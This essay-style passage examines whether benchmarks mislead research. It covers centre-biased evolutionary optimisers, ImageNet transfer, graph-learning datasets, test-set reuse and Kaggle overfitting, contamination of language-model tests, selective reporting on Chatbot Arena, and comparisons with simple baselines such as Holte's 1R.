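The clearest evidence that test problems can distort methods comes from an experiment of the kind Hooker wanted, on evolutionary optimisation. Evolutionary methods search for the input that makes a function as small as possible. They keep a population of candidate solutions, alter them partly at random, and favour the better ones. Their inventors often name them after animals, such as grey wolves or Harris's hawks, and one catalogue lists more than 250 methods presented as inspired by nature.

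Researchers often test optimization methods on a set of classic functions whose minimum is known. For many of these functions, the minimum is at zero, which is also the centre of the region to be searched. A method that favours the centre can therefore do well on them without being good at searching.

For example, suppose the task is to find the x between −100 and 100 that minimizes x². The answer is 0. A rule that ignores the function and halves x at every step gets an excellent result. Starting from 100, it reaches about 0.0001 after 20 steps, where x² is about 0.00000001. But if the function is (x + 20)², with its minimum at −20, the rule still ends up near 0, where the error is 400.

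Kůdela (2023), in *The Evolutionary Computation Methods No One Should Use*, looked for this behaviour in 90 methods from 1987 to 2022. He ran each one on 13 classic functions with 30 variables, allowed it 50,000 evaluations of the function, and averaged the error over 20 runs. He counted any error below 10⁻⁸ as 10⁻⁸, since the problem is then essentially solved. Then he moved every function by a tenth of the width of the search range and ran everything again. For each function he calculated

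r = error after the move / error before the move.

A method that really searches should have an r near 1, because the two problems are almost the same. Kůdela took the geometric mean of the 13 ratios, which limits the effect of a single extreme result, and called a method centre-biased if the mean was above 10.

The table compares two of the methods, LSHADE and the Runge Kutta Optimizer (RKO). LSHADE is the basis of many of the best entries in recent optimisation competitions. RKO dates from 2021, and its inventors had criticised other methods for faults that included biased testing on easy problems.

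| Function | LSHADE, before | LSHADE, after | RKO, before | RKO, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rastrigin | 10.8 | 11.0 | solved | 29.9 |
| Ackley | 0.0000002 | 0.0000003 | solved | 2.86 |
| Schwefel 2.21 | 0.005 | 0.004 | solved | 2.54 |
| Schwefel 2.26 | 164 | 180 | 4,190 | 4,900 |

Schwefel 2.26 is a useful check because its minimum was already far from the centre. RKO did poorly on it both before and after the move. Before the move, RKO beat LSHADE on six of the 13 functions, tied on four and lost on three. After the move, LSHADE won on all 13. The geometric mean of the ratios was 1.03 for LSHADE and about 74,000 for RKO.

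Of the 90 methods, 47 were centre-biased. The exact cut-off matters little, since 41 of them would still count as biased if it were 100 instead of 10. None of the 23 methods from before 2012 had the bias, but 23 of the 41 from 2012 to 2019 and 24 of the 26 from 2020 to 2022 did. Kůdela took the methods from two software collections, so these shares may not hold for the whole field.

This is direct evidence of distortion because the move changes only the location of the answer, and there is no reason for a practical problem's answer to be in the middle. The ratios in the thousands can't be explained by a central minimum being easier for any method to find, because a move of one tenth made almost no difference to LSHADE or to several older methods in Kůdela's test. A central minimum might still be easier to find in general. *A Deep Dive into Effects of Structural Bias on CMA-ES Performance*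 (2024) reports that variants of CMA-ES, another evolutionary method, did best with the minimum at the centre whatever their own bias.

The results fit Hooker's account well. Two of the first three biased methods, from 2012 and 2014, gathered thousands of citations and inspired many variants. Once such methods become baselines on centred functions, a new method without the bias will tend to lose to them, while a biased one can keep up. A critic exposed the flaw in one of them, Grey Wolf Optimizer, in 2019, but researchers went on using it in comparisons. We can't tell from the experiment whether any inventor knew about the bias, but selection would favour biased methods either way.

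Kůdela's title claims more than his figures support. A biased method can still search reasonably well, and the size of the ratio depends heavily on the 10⁻⁸ floor. Even after the move, RKO had a smaller error than differential evolution, a standard method from the 1990s, on 11 of the 13 functions. The results on the centred functions were misleading about how RKO compared with LSHADE.

The bias from test functions with a minimum at the centre has a simple, well-known fix. *A Prescription of Methodological Guidelines for Comparing Bio-inspired Optimization Algorithms* (2020) listed central minima as a typical source of bias and noted that newer test collections move the minimum and often rotate the functions too, but the old functions are still in use. In *Hybrid metaheuristics for architectural design optimization under small evaluation and wall-clock budgets* (2026), a comparison of optimisers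 for designing buildings, Harris Hawks Optimization came first on centred functions with 30 variables. It came last on the same functions when they were shifted and rotated, and it finished in the lower half on three engineering problems.

### Did ImageNet choose the wrong networks?

Image recognition researchers had a much larger and more realistic benchmark, but for years they also designed their methods largely around that one dataset. A neural network's architecture is the arrangement of its layers, including their number and width. Throughout the 2010s, researchers mostly judged new architectures by their accuracy on ImageNet, which has 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

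In *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?*, Tuggener, Schmidhuber and Stadelmann (2021) tested whether architectures that do well on ImageNet also suit other images. They randomly drew 500 architectures from a large family of convolutional networks, the dominant type at the time, all requiring roughly the same amount of computation. They trained each from scratch on ImageNet and eight other datasets, then compared the resulting rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two datasets rank the architectures in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other.

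| Dataset | Classes | Correlation with ImageNet | Correlation with a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insects | 291 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 7 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| MLC2008 (coral reefs) | 9 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-100 (everyday objects) | 100 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Concrete (cracks) | 2 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 10 | −0.10 | 0.45 |
| Natural (landscapes) | 6 | −0.38 | 0.19 |
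| Powerline (power lines) | 2 | −0.44 | 0.29 |

The zero for Concrete means little, because nearly every network scored almost perfectly on that dataset. The negative figures are more worrying. Tuggener and colleagues conclude that choosing an architecture by its ImageNet score is worse than choosing at random for Natural, Powerline and CIFAR-10.

For the last column, Tuggener and colleagues controlled for the number of classes, because ImageNet has far more than the other datasets. They made versions of ImageNet with 100, 10, 5 and 2 randomly chosen classes and compared each dataset with the version closest to it in number of classes. The average correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.51, and no correlations were still negative. Much of the disagreement therefore came from the number of classes rather than the content of the images.

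Designers often reuse the number of layers from one network in another. The best networks on ImageNet had at least ten blocks of layers, while the best on Powerline, Natural and CIFAR-100 had fewer than ten. Copying the depth of a successful ImageNet network would therefore have been a poor starting point for the other three datasets.

This is weaker evidence than Kůdela's because Tuggener and colleagues drew their architectures at random instead of selecting them on ImageNet. The correlations show that results on ImageNet don't always carry over to other datasets, but not that reliance on ImageNet made real architectures worse. To show that, researchers would have to compare architectures developed on ImageNet with ones developed on other datasets.

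The study also used small networks and trained them for only ten passes through ImageNet. Networks with similar computing requirements can differ little in accuracy, so their ranking can easily change. People often train a network on ImageNet and then adapt it to their own task, and ImageNet scores appear to be a better guide for that purpose. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) cites a 2019 experiment in which 16 networks trained on ImageNet ranked almost the same on other image tasks. It also cites a test in which six influential learning algorithms that had improved results on ImageNet brought similar improvements on ImageNot, a dataset built as an alternative. Those improvements should have been smaller if the algorithms had succeeded on ImageNet mainly by fitting its quirks.

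Newer work falls between these results. In *Beyond ImageNet*, Zhang, Ding and Liu (2025) trained 11 small networks, of the kind that run on phones, from scratch on seven datasets. One was Imagenette, a ten-class extract from ImageNet. Spearman correlations with Imagenette, calculated from the networks' accuracies, were between 0.56 and 0.68 for five of the other datasets and 0.20 for HAM10000. These figures are rough because there were only 11 networks, but none is negative. Some networks still ranked much lower on other datasets than on Imagenette. TinyNet, for example, came sixth on Imagenette but last at telling dog breeds apart.

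In *BioBench*, Stevens (2025) tested 46 pretrained models on nine ecology tasks, such as identifying plankton and recognising animal behaviour in drone videos. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and the average ecology score was 0.55. Among models with more than 75 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, it was 0.42, and Stevens argues that ImageNet is no longer a reliable guide for scientific images. The drop is less certain than it looks, because the margin of error for the 0.42 figure runs from 0.15 to 0.65, and leaving out the weak models would tend to lower a correlation anyway. ImageNet and the ecology average also have the same top model, SigLIP 2, in Stevens's table of the best model from each family.

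### Graph learning and its three citation networks

In graph learning, researchers have questioned both the rankings and the datasets. A graph here is a set of items, called nodes, with links between them, such as scientific papers linked by citations. A graph neural network classifies a node by combining information about it with information from its neighbours. For example, it can predict a paper's subject from the words in that paper and in the papers it cites.

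Several early graph neural networks were tested only on three citation networks, CORA, CiteSeer and PubMed, always with the same training/test split. In *Pitfalls of Graph Neural Network Evaluation*, Shchur, Mumme and colleagues (2018) reran four of these models on that split and on another random split of the same size. These are the accuracies of three of the four, in per cent.

| Model | CORA, usual division | CORA, new division | PubMed, usual division | PubMed, new division |
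|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 81.9 | 79.0 | 79.0 | 69.5 |
| GAT | 82.8 | 77.9 | 77.0 | 69.5 |
| MoNet | 82.2 | 77.9 | 77.7 | 70.7 |

GAT, the more elaborate model, beat GCN on CORA with the usual data split but lost to it with the new one. On PubMed, GCN fell from first place to a tie for last with the new split. A researcher who used only the usual split could have chosen the wrong model to build on for either dataset.

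Shchur and colleagues then used 100 random divisions of eight datasets, with 20 runs on each division. GCN, one of the simpler models, had the best average, but the leading models were often less than one percentage point apart. People had drawn wrong conclusions about small differences from the fixed division, but they were right that graph networks were useful on these data, since the better ones clearly beat methods that used only the links or only the words.

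In the same study, Shchur and colleagues chose each model's tuning parameters by its average accuracy on CORA and CiteSeer, two citation networks, and kept them for the other datasets. GAT then scored below 40 per cent accuracy in 138 of 2,000 runs on Amazon Photo, a network of products. The researchers did not establish the cause, but the settings are one possible explanation, so GAT's low average may not reflect its design alone.

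Better ways of dividing a dataset do not help if the dataset is a poor test of the method. Bechler-Speicher, Finkelshtein and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that many graph benchmarks have little practical importance, and that in some of them the links are irrelevant to the task. Two-dimensional graphs of molecules, for example, are very common in these benchmarks, although a molecule's properties often depend on its three-dimensional shape.

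To test whether the links between atoms help graph networks, researchers replaced the chemical bonds in three datasets of molecules with a fixed, regular pattern of links unrelated to chemistry. They trained three types of graph network on the real bonds and on the fake ones. In five of the nine comparisons, the networks trained on fake links did about as well or better.

The result is striking but not very solid. The average score was higher with fake links in only three of the nine comparisons. Two more count as matches because the results varied so much between runs, and there were only three runs of each. On one dataset, BACE, two of the three network types scored about 53 with the real bonds, on a scale where guessing scores 50. Networks that have learned so little are a poor guide to whether the bonds contain useful information. On another dataset, BBBP, all three network types scored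 higher with the real bonds.

Their evidence on outdated baselines is stronger. On a large molecular dataset, papers introducing graph transformers, a newer type of model, usually compared them with a 2021 result for an older type of network. The older network's error was 0.120, against 0.083 for the best transformer. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues enlarged the older network, retuned it and gave it some extra features that transformers also use, which reduced its error to 0.090. About four fifths of the transformer's apparent advantage therefore came from the outdated baseline. They add that more tuning might improve the transformers too.

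Bechler-Speicher and colleagues acknowledge that graph networks have had successes in weather forecasting and the discovery of new antibiotics. Geometric deep learning, a neighbouring field that works with three-dimensional objects such as proteins, is thriving, and they credit this partly to benchmarks based on real applications.

Other researchers have mostly taken up the criticism and tried to measure the problem. In *Measuring Structure in Graph Benchmark Datasets Using Graph Invariants*, von Moos, Alain and Rieck (2026) described each graph by a list of numbers that depend only on its shape. One is the Wiener index, the sum of the shortest distances between all pairs of nodes, which is 10 for a chain of four nodes and 6 if all four are linked to each other. They gave such numbers, alone or with simple summaries of the nodes, to XGBoost, a standard decision-tree method. Across 26 datasets,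 these simple models were often as good as graph networks and sometimes better. This complaint differs from Bechler-Speicher's, because a dataset can depend on the shape of its graphs and still be a poor test of graph networks if a short list of numbers captures that shape well enough.

New datasets have also followed, including *GraphBench* (2025), a collection designed to answer these criticisms. *The Universal Classifier for Graph Learning* (2026), which presents a new model, uses GraphBench's electronic circuits. It leaves out two popular datasets, Squirrel and Chameleon, because their duplicate nodes leak answers from the training data into the test data.

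Most of the field has been slower to change. Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, used language models to extract 27,723 results from 885 papers. Use of one group of old datasets has declined, but use of the group that includes Squirrel, Texas and Cornell has grown. Among the 2025 conference papers that used at least one of five major groups of benchmarks, 42.4 per cent used this group. Its datasets are small, and some have data leakage. In 57.3 per cent of the papers that report results on Cornell, every graph method scored below the best known result for a plain neural network that ignores the links. That comparison is a little harsh, because the best result from many papers is partly luck and some of the plain-network results came after the papers being judged.

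Ritzert also found outdated baselines. In 67.1 per cent of the papers he could check, at least one method had a significantly better result in another paper that was already available. Some of these gaps may come from differences in how the papers ran their tests, which the extraction cannot always detect. Where the gap is real, a new method can look like an improvement, and lead others to build on it, only because its rival was badly tuned. The problem was less common on the Open Graph Benchmark, which has a public leaderboard that lists the best scores.

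## Does repeated use of the same test data make its rankings wrong?

A public leaderboard makes strong baselines easy to find, but it also encourages researchers to score thousands of methods on the same test set. That raises the risk of adaptive overfitting, in which lucky results inflate the scores. A 1973 textbook that Barocas and colleagues quote already called this practice "training on the testing data" and warned that it often goes unnoticed until someone collects new samples.

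### How far luck can go with 154 patients

Suppose a team trains on four fifths of the Pima data and holds back the other 154 women as a test set. A method's true accuracy is the share it would get right among an endless supply of similar women. If that is 77 per cent, the score on these 154 will typically miss it by one standard error:

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.77 × 0.23 / 154) = 0.034,

or 3.4 percentage points. Now suppose the team tries 20 methods, all with a true accuracy of 77 per cent, and reports the best. If the methods made their errors independently, the best of 20 would on average land 1.87 standard errors above the truth, or about 6 points. The team would report 83 per cent for a method that is no better than the other 19.

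The methods' errors are correlated, because all 20 are tested on the same women. Some women are hard for every method to classify, such as one who has diabetes despite low blood glucose. If the test set includes many of them, all 20 scores fall together and the ranking stays the same. Only the cases on which methods disagree can separate their scores. If two equally accurate methods are both right or both wrong on a share s of the n test cases, the standard error of the gap between their scores is √((1 − s)/n).

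Any two independent methods with 77 per cent accuracy would both be right or both be wrong on 65 per cent of cases. If they agree in this way on 85 per cent, the average amount by which the winner's score exceeds its true accuracy falls from about 6 points to about 4.

A test set this small can also rank a worse method above a better one. Suppose one method really is two percentage points better than another, and they agree on 85 per cent of cases. With 154 women, the standard error of the measured difference is 3.1 points, so the worse method comes out ahead about one time in four. With 10,000 women, the standard error would be 0.4 points, and the order would almost certainly be right.

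In these examples the team chose its methods in advance. Much larger errors are possible when someone uses earlier scores to design the next attempt. For example, if a contestant submits 1,000 sets of random guesses on a test with 10,000 yes-or-no questions, the luckiest set will score about 51.6 per cent. But the contestant can also reverse every answer in the sets that scored below 50 per cent, then combine all 1,000 sets by taking the majority answer to each question. The combined answers will score about 60 per cent on this test and 50 per cent on any other.

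According to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019), the error from testing k methods on n test cases can grow like √(log k / n) if researchers fix the methods in advance, but like √(k/n) if they use a strategy similar to this contestant's. At the second rate, popular test sets would soon be worthless.

### Rebuilding ImageNet's test set

To see whether that had happened, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, made new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, which researchers had competed on for almost ten years. The team returned to the original image sources, followed the original labelling instructions, and collected 10,000 new images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10. They then scored existing models on the new images. These are some of the results, with accuracy in per cent.

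| Dataset and model | Old test set | New test set | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10: ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 23 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10: random features | 85.6 | 73.1 | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet: PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet: NASNet | 82.5 | 72.2 | 4 | 1 |
| ImageNet: ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet: AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 | 64 |

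Every model scored lower on the new test sets, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the ranking hardly changed. The newer and better models tended to lose less. Adaptive overfitting should have the opposite effect, because the developers of the newest models had the most earlier scores to learn from. Each extra point on the old test set came with about 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and about 1.1 for ImageNet.

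Part of that pattern is a ceiling effect, since a model at 98 per cent has little room to improve. The probit scale, which Recht and colleagues also use, corrects for this by stretching differences near 100 per cent. On that scale, the gap between the best and worst CIFAR-10 models in the table is the same on both test sets, and the gap between PNASNet and AlexNet is about 6 per cent smaller on the new ImageNet test set. The smaller gap could reflect a little adaptive overfitting on ImageNet, but not enough to change the ranking much.

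Recht and colleagues think the scores fell mainly because the new images were slightly harder. They had asked several workers whether each picture showed a given object, and they built three ImageNet test sets that differed in how often the workers said yes. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the set that best matched the original's rate of yes answers, 3.2 points lower on a set with a higher rate, and 2.1 points higher on the set with the highest rate. All three sets came from the same pool, and the team had removed incorrect labels. An ImageNet score therefore depends heavily on details of how people chose the pictures.

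If reuse had inflated every model's score by the same amount, their design could not have distinguished this from the effect of a harder test set. The published scores would then be wrong, but the ranking would be unaffected.

### The evidence from 120 competitions

Kaggle's machine-learning competitions provide a cleaner test. The site usually divides each test set at random into a public part, which determines the running leaderboard, and a private part, which determines the winners. Contestants see only their public scores until the end. Because both parts come from the same source, harder cases cannot explain a large gap between a contestant's public and private scores.

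*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Of the 34 scored by accuracy, the busiest had 35,247 submissions and 249,344 public test cases. In most of the 34, the average gap between public and private scores was within two points and as likely to be negative as positive, as would be expected from chance. Even among the top tenth of submissions, the gaps that looked like overfitting were usually below one point.

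Five competitions had larger gaps. One had not divided its data at random. Three had public or private test sets of only 90, 100 and 209 cases, and the fifth had about 4,000 cases from just seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 cases as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting, though they want broader evidence before treating it as a rule. The Pima example, with 154 women, is similar in size to the three small test sets.

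They compared scores instead of ranks because, when hundreds of entries have almost the same score, tiny random changes can reshuffle the ranks without any overfitting. A determined contestant can still distort the top of a ranking. *Towards impactful challenges* (2023) describes one who set up a program to submit slightly altered entries five times a day, the maximum allowed. He finished first on the public leaderboard and seventh on the private one.

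Repeated use of the same test data seems to make rankings wrong only rarely, partly because most models make similar errors. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models and found that a typical pair was either both right or both wrong on 85 per cent of images. The figure would have been 62 per cent if their errors had been independent. ImageNet's test set is also large, with 50,000 images. By a standard calculation, that is enough to score 257,397 models chosen in advance, with a 95 per cent chance that every score is within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. Allowing for the similarity between models raises that number of models about fourfold.

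Researchers also learn less from failed attempts than the contestant with the random guesses did. In *The Ladder* (2015), Blum and Hardt describe a leaderboard algorithm that limits this feedback. It announces a new score only if that score beats the previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. On a Kaggle competition with 3,600 public test cases, the algorithm produced nearly the same rankings as Kaggle's own system. Barocas and colleagues suggest that publication has a similar effect, because researchers tend to publish only models that clearly beat earlier ones. But *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a flaw in the Ladder that allows severe overfitting when the test set is small.

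### Does the order hold on different images?

A ranking can stay correct when test data is reused and still be a poor guide to other data. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, took 19 networks already trained on ImageNet and trained them further on six practical tasks, with extensive tuning for each. The images in these tasks were not scraped from the web. The next table covers the networks with more than 70 per cent accuracy on ImageNet. The slope is the average gain in the task score, on a scale of 0 to 100, for each extra percentage point of ImageNet accuracy.

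| Task | Classes | Training images | Slope | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proteins under a microscope | 28 | 22,582 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Animals in camera traps | 15 | 14,071 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Melanoma | 2 | 46,372 | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| Cassava leaf disease | 5 | 17,118 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 5 | 2,930 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Land use from satellites | 10 | 21,600 | 0.00 | 0.05 |

On the eye disease task, a ten-point gain on ImageNet came with a gain of about a tenth of a point. Higher scores were possible, since training on copies of the images with altered colours and angles added about three points. The satellite result is weaker evidence, because every network above 60 per cent on ImageNet already scored more than 98.5 per cent on the satellite task. Results can also depend on the measure. When Fang and colleagues scored the melanoma task by plain accuracy, the networks'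 ranking was closer to their ImageNet ranking.

*ImageNot* (Salaudeen and Hardt, 2024) reached a much more favourable conclusion. Its dataset has 1,000 classes with 1,000 images each, about the same size as ImageNet, but none of the same classes. A program chose the images from the web by their captions, and nobody checked the labels. Salaudeen and Hardt trained nine well-known architectures from scratch. They gave each the same tuning budget and fixed the rules in advance, so they could not keep adjusting a model until it reached its expected rank.

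The best network scored about 60 per cent, compared with 85 per cent on ImageNet, but all nine finished in exactly the same order. The improvements matched as well, with the best network about one and a half times as accurate as AlexNet on both datasets. (*The Benchmarking Epistemology* describes a comparison of six algorithms, but the 2024 text covers nine.)

The two studies can both be right because their datasets differ from ImageNet in different ways. ImageNot has new subjects and noisier labels, but it matches ImageNet in size and number of classes, and its images also come from the web. The practical tasks have at most 28 classes and far fewer images, many of them from microscopes, clinics or satellites. An architecture that learns well from a million photographs may have no advantage with 3,000 eye scans.

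Fang and colleagues doubt that size or the number of classes is the main reason, because CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, yet scores on it closely followed scores on ImageNet in the same test. They suspect that the source of the images matters more. Tuggener and colleagues' experiment gives some support to size or the number of classes as the explanation, because cutting ImageNet down to fewer classes made its ranking agree better with those of other datasets. However, they trained their networks from scratch, while Fang and colleagues started with networks already trained on ImageNet. Settling the question would require varying the source, the size and the number of classes separately.

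Large test sets can therefore give reliable rankings even after heavy reuse, but this does not justify using small or unrepresentative ones. Pima is too small to distinguish methods that differ by one or two percentage points. RLdata10000 has 1,000 true matches, so a false negative rate near 5 per cent has a standard error of only 0.7 percentage points, and reuse is unlikely to be its main weakness. However, its records contain lightly altered German names, so even a precise error rate on them is poor evidence of how well a method would work on lists of people killed in Raqqa.

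### Language models and leaked questions

Language models bring a further risk because they learn from web text, which can include published test questions and their answers. Suppose a model would normally answer 70 per cent of a 1,000-question test correctly. If it has memorised the answers to 100 of the questions, it will score about 73 per cent and rank above a model that scores 72 per cent without any memorised answers. Similarity between the models does not keep the ranking correct, because a leak can help one model and not another.

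Even when the test questions are kept secret, the scores reveal a little about them. ARC Prize, a competition based on abstract puzzles, used the same 100 private tasks for years. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on them by 2024 and acknowledged a risk of overfitting.

Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard now run by LMArena, collects new questions all the time. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings, and a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64 per cent of the time.

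Developers can still tailor a model to such a leaderboard. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained one model on no Arena data and another on a mix that was 70 per cent Arena data. The first had a win rate of 23.5 per cent on ArenaHard, a set of similar prompts, and the second 49.9 per cent. The Arena data had limited benefit on other tasks.

Singh and colleagues' best-known complaint is about selective reporting. They found that a few companies privately tested many versions of a model and then published the rating of only one. Meta had 27 private versions on the site shortly before it released Llama 4. In a simulation, picking the best version raised the rating considerably, although their text gives two different figures, about 100 points from 10 versions and about 50 from 20. Several of them work for Cohere, which also enters models on the leaderboard.

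Singh and colleagues then submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069. Four other models ranked between them. The margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlap, so a 17-point difference is not unusual. But a company that can pick its best result benefits from this kind of luck. With margins that wide, the best of 27 identical copies would gain about 20 points on average. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097. That gap could reflect a real difference in quality, in which case choosing the better version would be legitimate.

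LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* states that all developers may test several versions and that the bias "vanishes rapidly" as new votes arrive. *Feedback on Figure 7* objects that the simulation's result depends entirely on how much the simulated ratings were allowed to vary. Its own simulation, with 50 identical versions, produced an effect about a tenth as large.

New votes gradually remove the effect of luck. If a rating combines 2,000 votes from private testing with 2,000 later ones, about half of the lucky excess remains. LMArena promised to mark a model's rating as provisional until the model has received 2,000 new votes, if its developer had tested more than ten versions at the same time. But more votes cannot correct for a model designed to please voters. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that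 its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

### Do language benchmarks agree with one another?

Recent studies have compared how different benchmarks rank language models. They often use Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of models that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 1 means the rankings are identical, and a τ of 0 means they agree on half of the pairs.

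| Comparison | Models | τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish exam questions and a translated English test | 29 | 0.89 | 94.5% |
| Different prompts for the same summarising task | 15 | 0.68 | 84% |
| Conversations in European languages and LMArena | 5 | 0.60 | 80% |
| The same conversations and GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 5 | 0.40 | 70% |
| The same conversations and BrowseComp (web research) | 5 | 0.00 | 50% |

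The Swedish figure comes from *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), which found almost the same agreement for Estonian and Lithuanian tests. In all three languages, the same five models came top on both the local and the translated test. The paper cautions that strong models do well on many benchmarks, so a high τ may reflect general ability more than a close connection between the two tests.

In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, even rewording the prompt changed the exact order of the models, although the strongest and weakest groups remained separate. The last three rows, from *Language Equality has a Price* (2026), are only descriptive because five models form just ten pairs, so a single swap changes τ by 0.2.

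Rankings also tend to agree more closely when the models differ widely in ability, as AlexNet and its successors do. People choosing a language model usually care about the few at the top, where the differences are smallest. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) compared an overall ranking with separate rankings for each language and found that they largely agreed, but less consistently on which model came first. Someone who relies on the overall score could therefore pick the wrong model for a particular language.

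## What do comparisons with simpler methods show?

Even a correct ranking of methods doesn't show whether any of them was needed. Suppose a new predictor classifies 77 per cent of the Pima women correctly. Predicting "no diabetes" for all of them would be right 65 per cent of the time. The computer scientist Robert Holte reported in *Elaboration on Two Points* (2006) that a rule based on only one measurement gets about 74 per cent. The new predictor would therefore improve on that rule by about three percentage points.

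When a simple method does as well as a new one, the new method may add nothing, or it may add something that tests on that dataset cannot reveal. Importance sampling's near-perfect result on Pima left this doubt about Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. To resolve it, researchers need to compare the methods on data where the simple one does badly. Until then, a tie gives no reason to prefer the new method, but it does not prove the method useless.

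### How far one question goes

*Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets* (Holte, 1993) compared a program called 1R with C4, then a leading program for building decision trees. A decision tree classifies each case through a series of tests, and the result of each test determines the next. 1R uses only one attribute. For each attribute in the training data, it finds the most common class for every value or range of values, and it keeps the attribute that gives the fewest errors. For example, it sorts mushrooms into edible and poisonous by smell alone.

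Holte ran both programs on 16 datasets: 14 from the UCI repository and two variants of those. He trained them on two thirds of each dataset, tested them on the rest, and averaged the results of 25 random splits. The first column of figures shows the accuracy of always giving the most common answer.

| Dataset | Most common answer | 1R | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 51.8 | 98.4 | 100.0 |
| Votes in Congress | 61.4 | 95.2 | 95.6 |
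| Iris | 33.3 | 93.5 | 93.8 |
| Heart disease | 54.5 | 73.4 | 73.6 |
| Breast cancer | 70.3 | 68.7 | 72.0 |
| Soybean diseases | 36.2 | 81.0 | 97.5 |
| Chess endgames | 52.2 | 67.6 | 99.2 |

On 14 of the 16 datasets, 1R was on average 3.1 percentage points less accurate than C4. The breast cancer result shows that a near-tie does not always mean the problem is easy. Hardly any learning program had been more than two points more accurate on that dataset than always guessing the most common answer, probably because the attributes are weak predictors of the outcome.

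Soybean and chess were the two exceptions. Holte pointed out that a one-question rule can give only as many different answers as its attribute has values. In a larger soybean dataset with 15 diseases, no attribute has more than ten values, so no such rule could exceed 86 per cent. Almost all the chess attributes are yes-or-no, but so are those in the voting data, where 1R did well. Finding out whether a dataset is too easy therefore requires running a simple method on it, not just reading a description of the data.

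*In Defense of C4.5*, a reply to Holte, argues that the gap is small in absolute terms but still significant. In the mushroom dataset, for example, an error rate of 1.6 per cent means about 130 mistakes among 8,124 mushrooms, while C4 made none.

Holte recommended a "simplicity-first methodology" rather than abandoning complex methods. Researchers would start with the simplest rule and move to a more complex one only if the results were not good enough. In Holte's 2006 figures, adding a second question raises accuracy from 73.6 to 74.8 per cent on Pima and from 66.1 to 86.9 per cent on the chess data. Researchers who tested a new tree-building method only on Pima would have little chance of showing that the extra questions mattered.

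### Is 90 per cent of the gain most of the progress?

Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, drew a wider conclusion. He took ten datasets at random from a large collection of published results and compared the best error rate he could find with that of linear discriminant analysis, a method from the 1930s that adds up weighted measurements and applies a cut-off. He then calculated how much of the possible improvement the old method achieved:

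share = (m₀ − m_L) / (m₀ − m_T),

where m₀ is the error rate of always choosing the most common class, m_L that of the linear method and m_T that of the best one. The next table gives the error rates in per cent for five of the ten datasets. The last column is m_L divided by m_T.

| Dataset | Most common class | Linear | Best found | Share | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image segmentation | 76.0 | 8.3 | 1.4 | 91% | 5.9 |
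| Satellite images | 75.8 | 16.0 | 8.5 | 89% | 1.9 |
| Votes in Congress | 38.6 | 4.6 | 2.7 | 95% | 1.7 |
| Breast cancer (Wisconsin) | 34.5 | 3.8 | 2.6 | 96% | 1.5 |
| Pima | 35.0 | 22.1 | 19.8 | 85% | 1.1 |

The share was at least 85 per cent on every dataset and over 90 per cent on most. Hand argued that the remainder often disappears in practice, because conditions change after a classifier is built. A bank that defines default as three months in arrears may later prefer four, and its new customers may differ from its old ones. Such changes can easily outweigh a gain of one or two points on the original data.

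Friedman (2006), in *Comment*, read the same table differently. On more than half of the datasets, the linear method made at least 45 per cent more errors than the best method. He noted that if a program that reads postcodes makes twice as many mistakes, the post office pays twice as much to handle misdirected mail. He added that the old methods fail completely on some newer problems, such as genetic data with more predictors than cases.

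In *Rejoinder*, Hand accepted that advances had been substantial and that the ratio of errors might be the right measure for postcodes, where conditions are fairly stable. He still doubted that the advances were as great in practice as people often claimed. Friedman's measure seems better when each error has consequences and the data will not change much. Pima doesn't look like a good dataset for comparing classifiers by either measure. Its share is the lowest in Hand's table, but its ratio is also one of the smallest, because even the best method misclassifies a fifth of the women. That best result is also the luckiest of many attempts, so the true gap is probably smaller than 2.3 points.

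Simple methods have also held up in newer fields, as von Moos and colleagues found on graph benchmarks in 2026.

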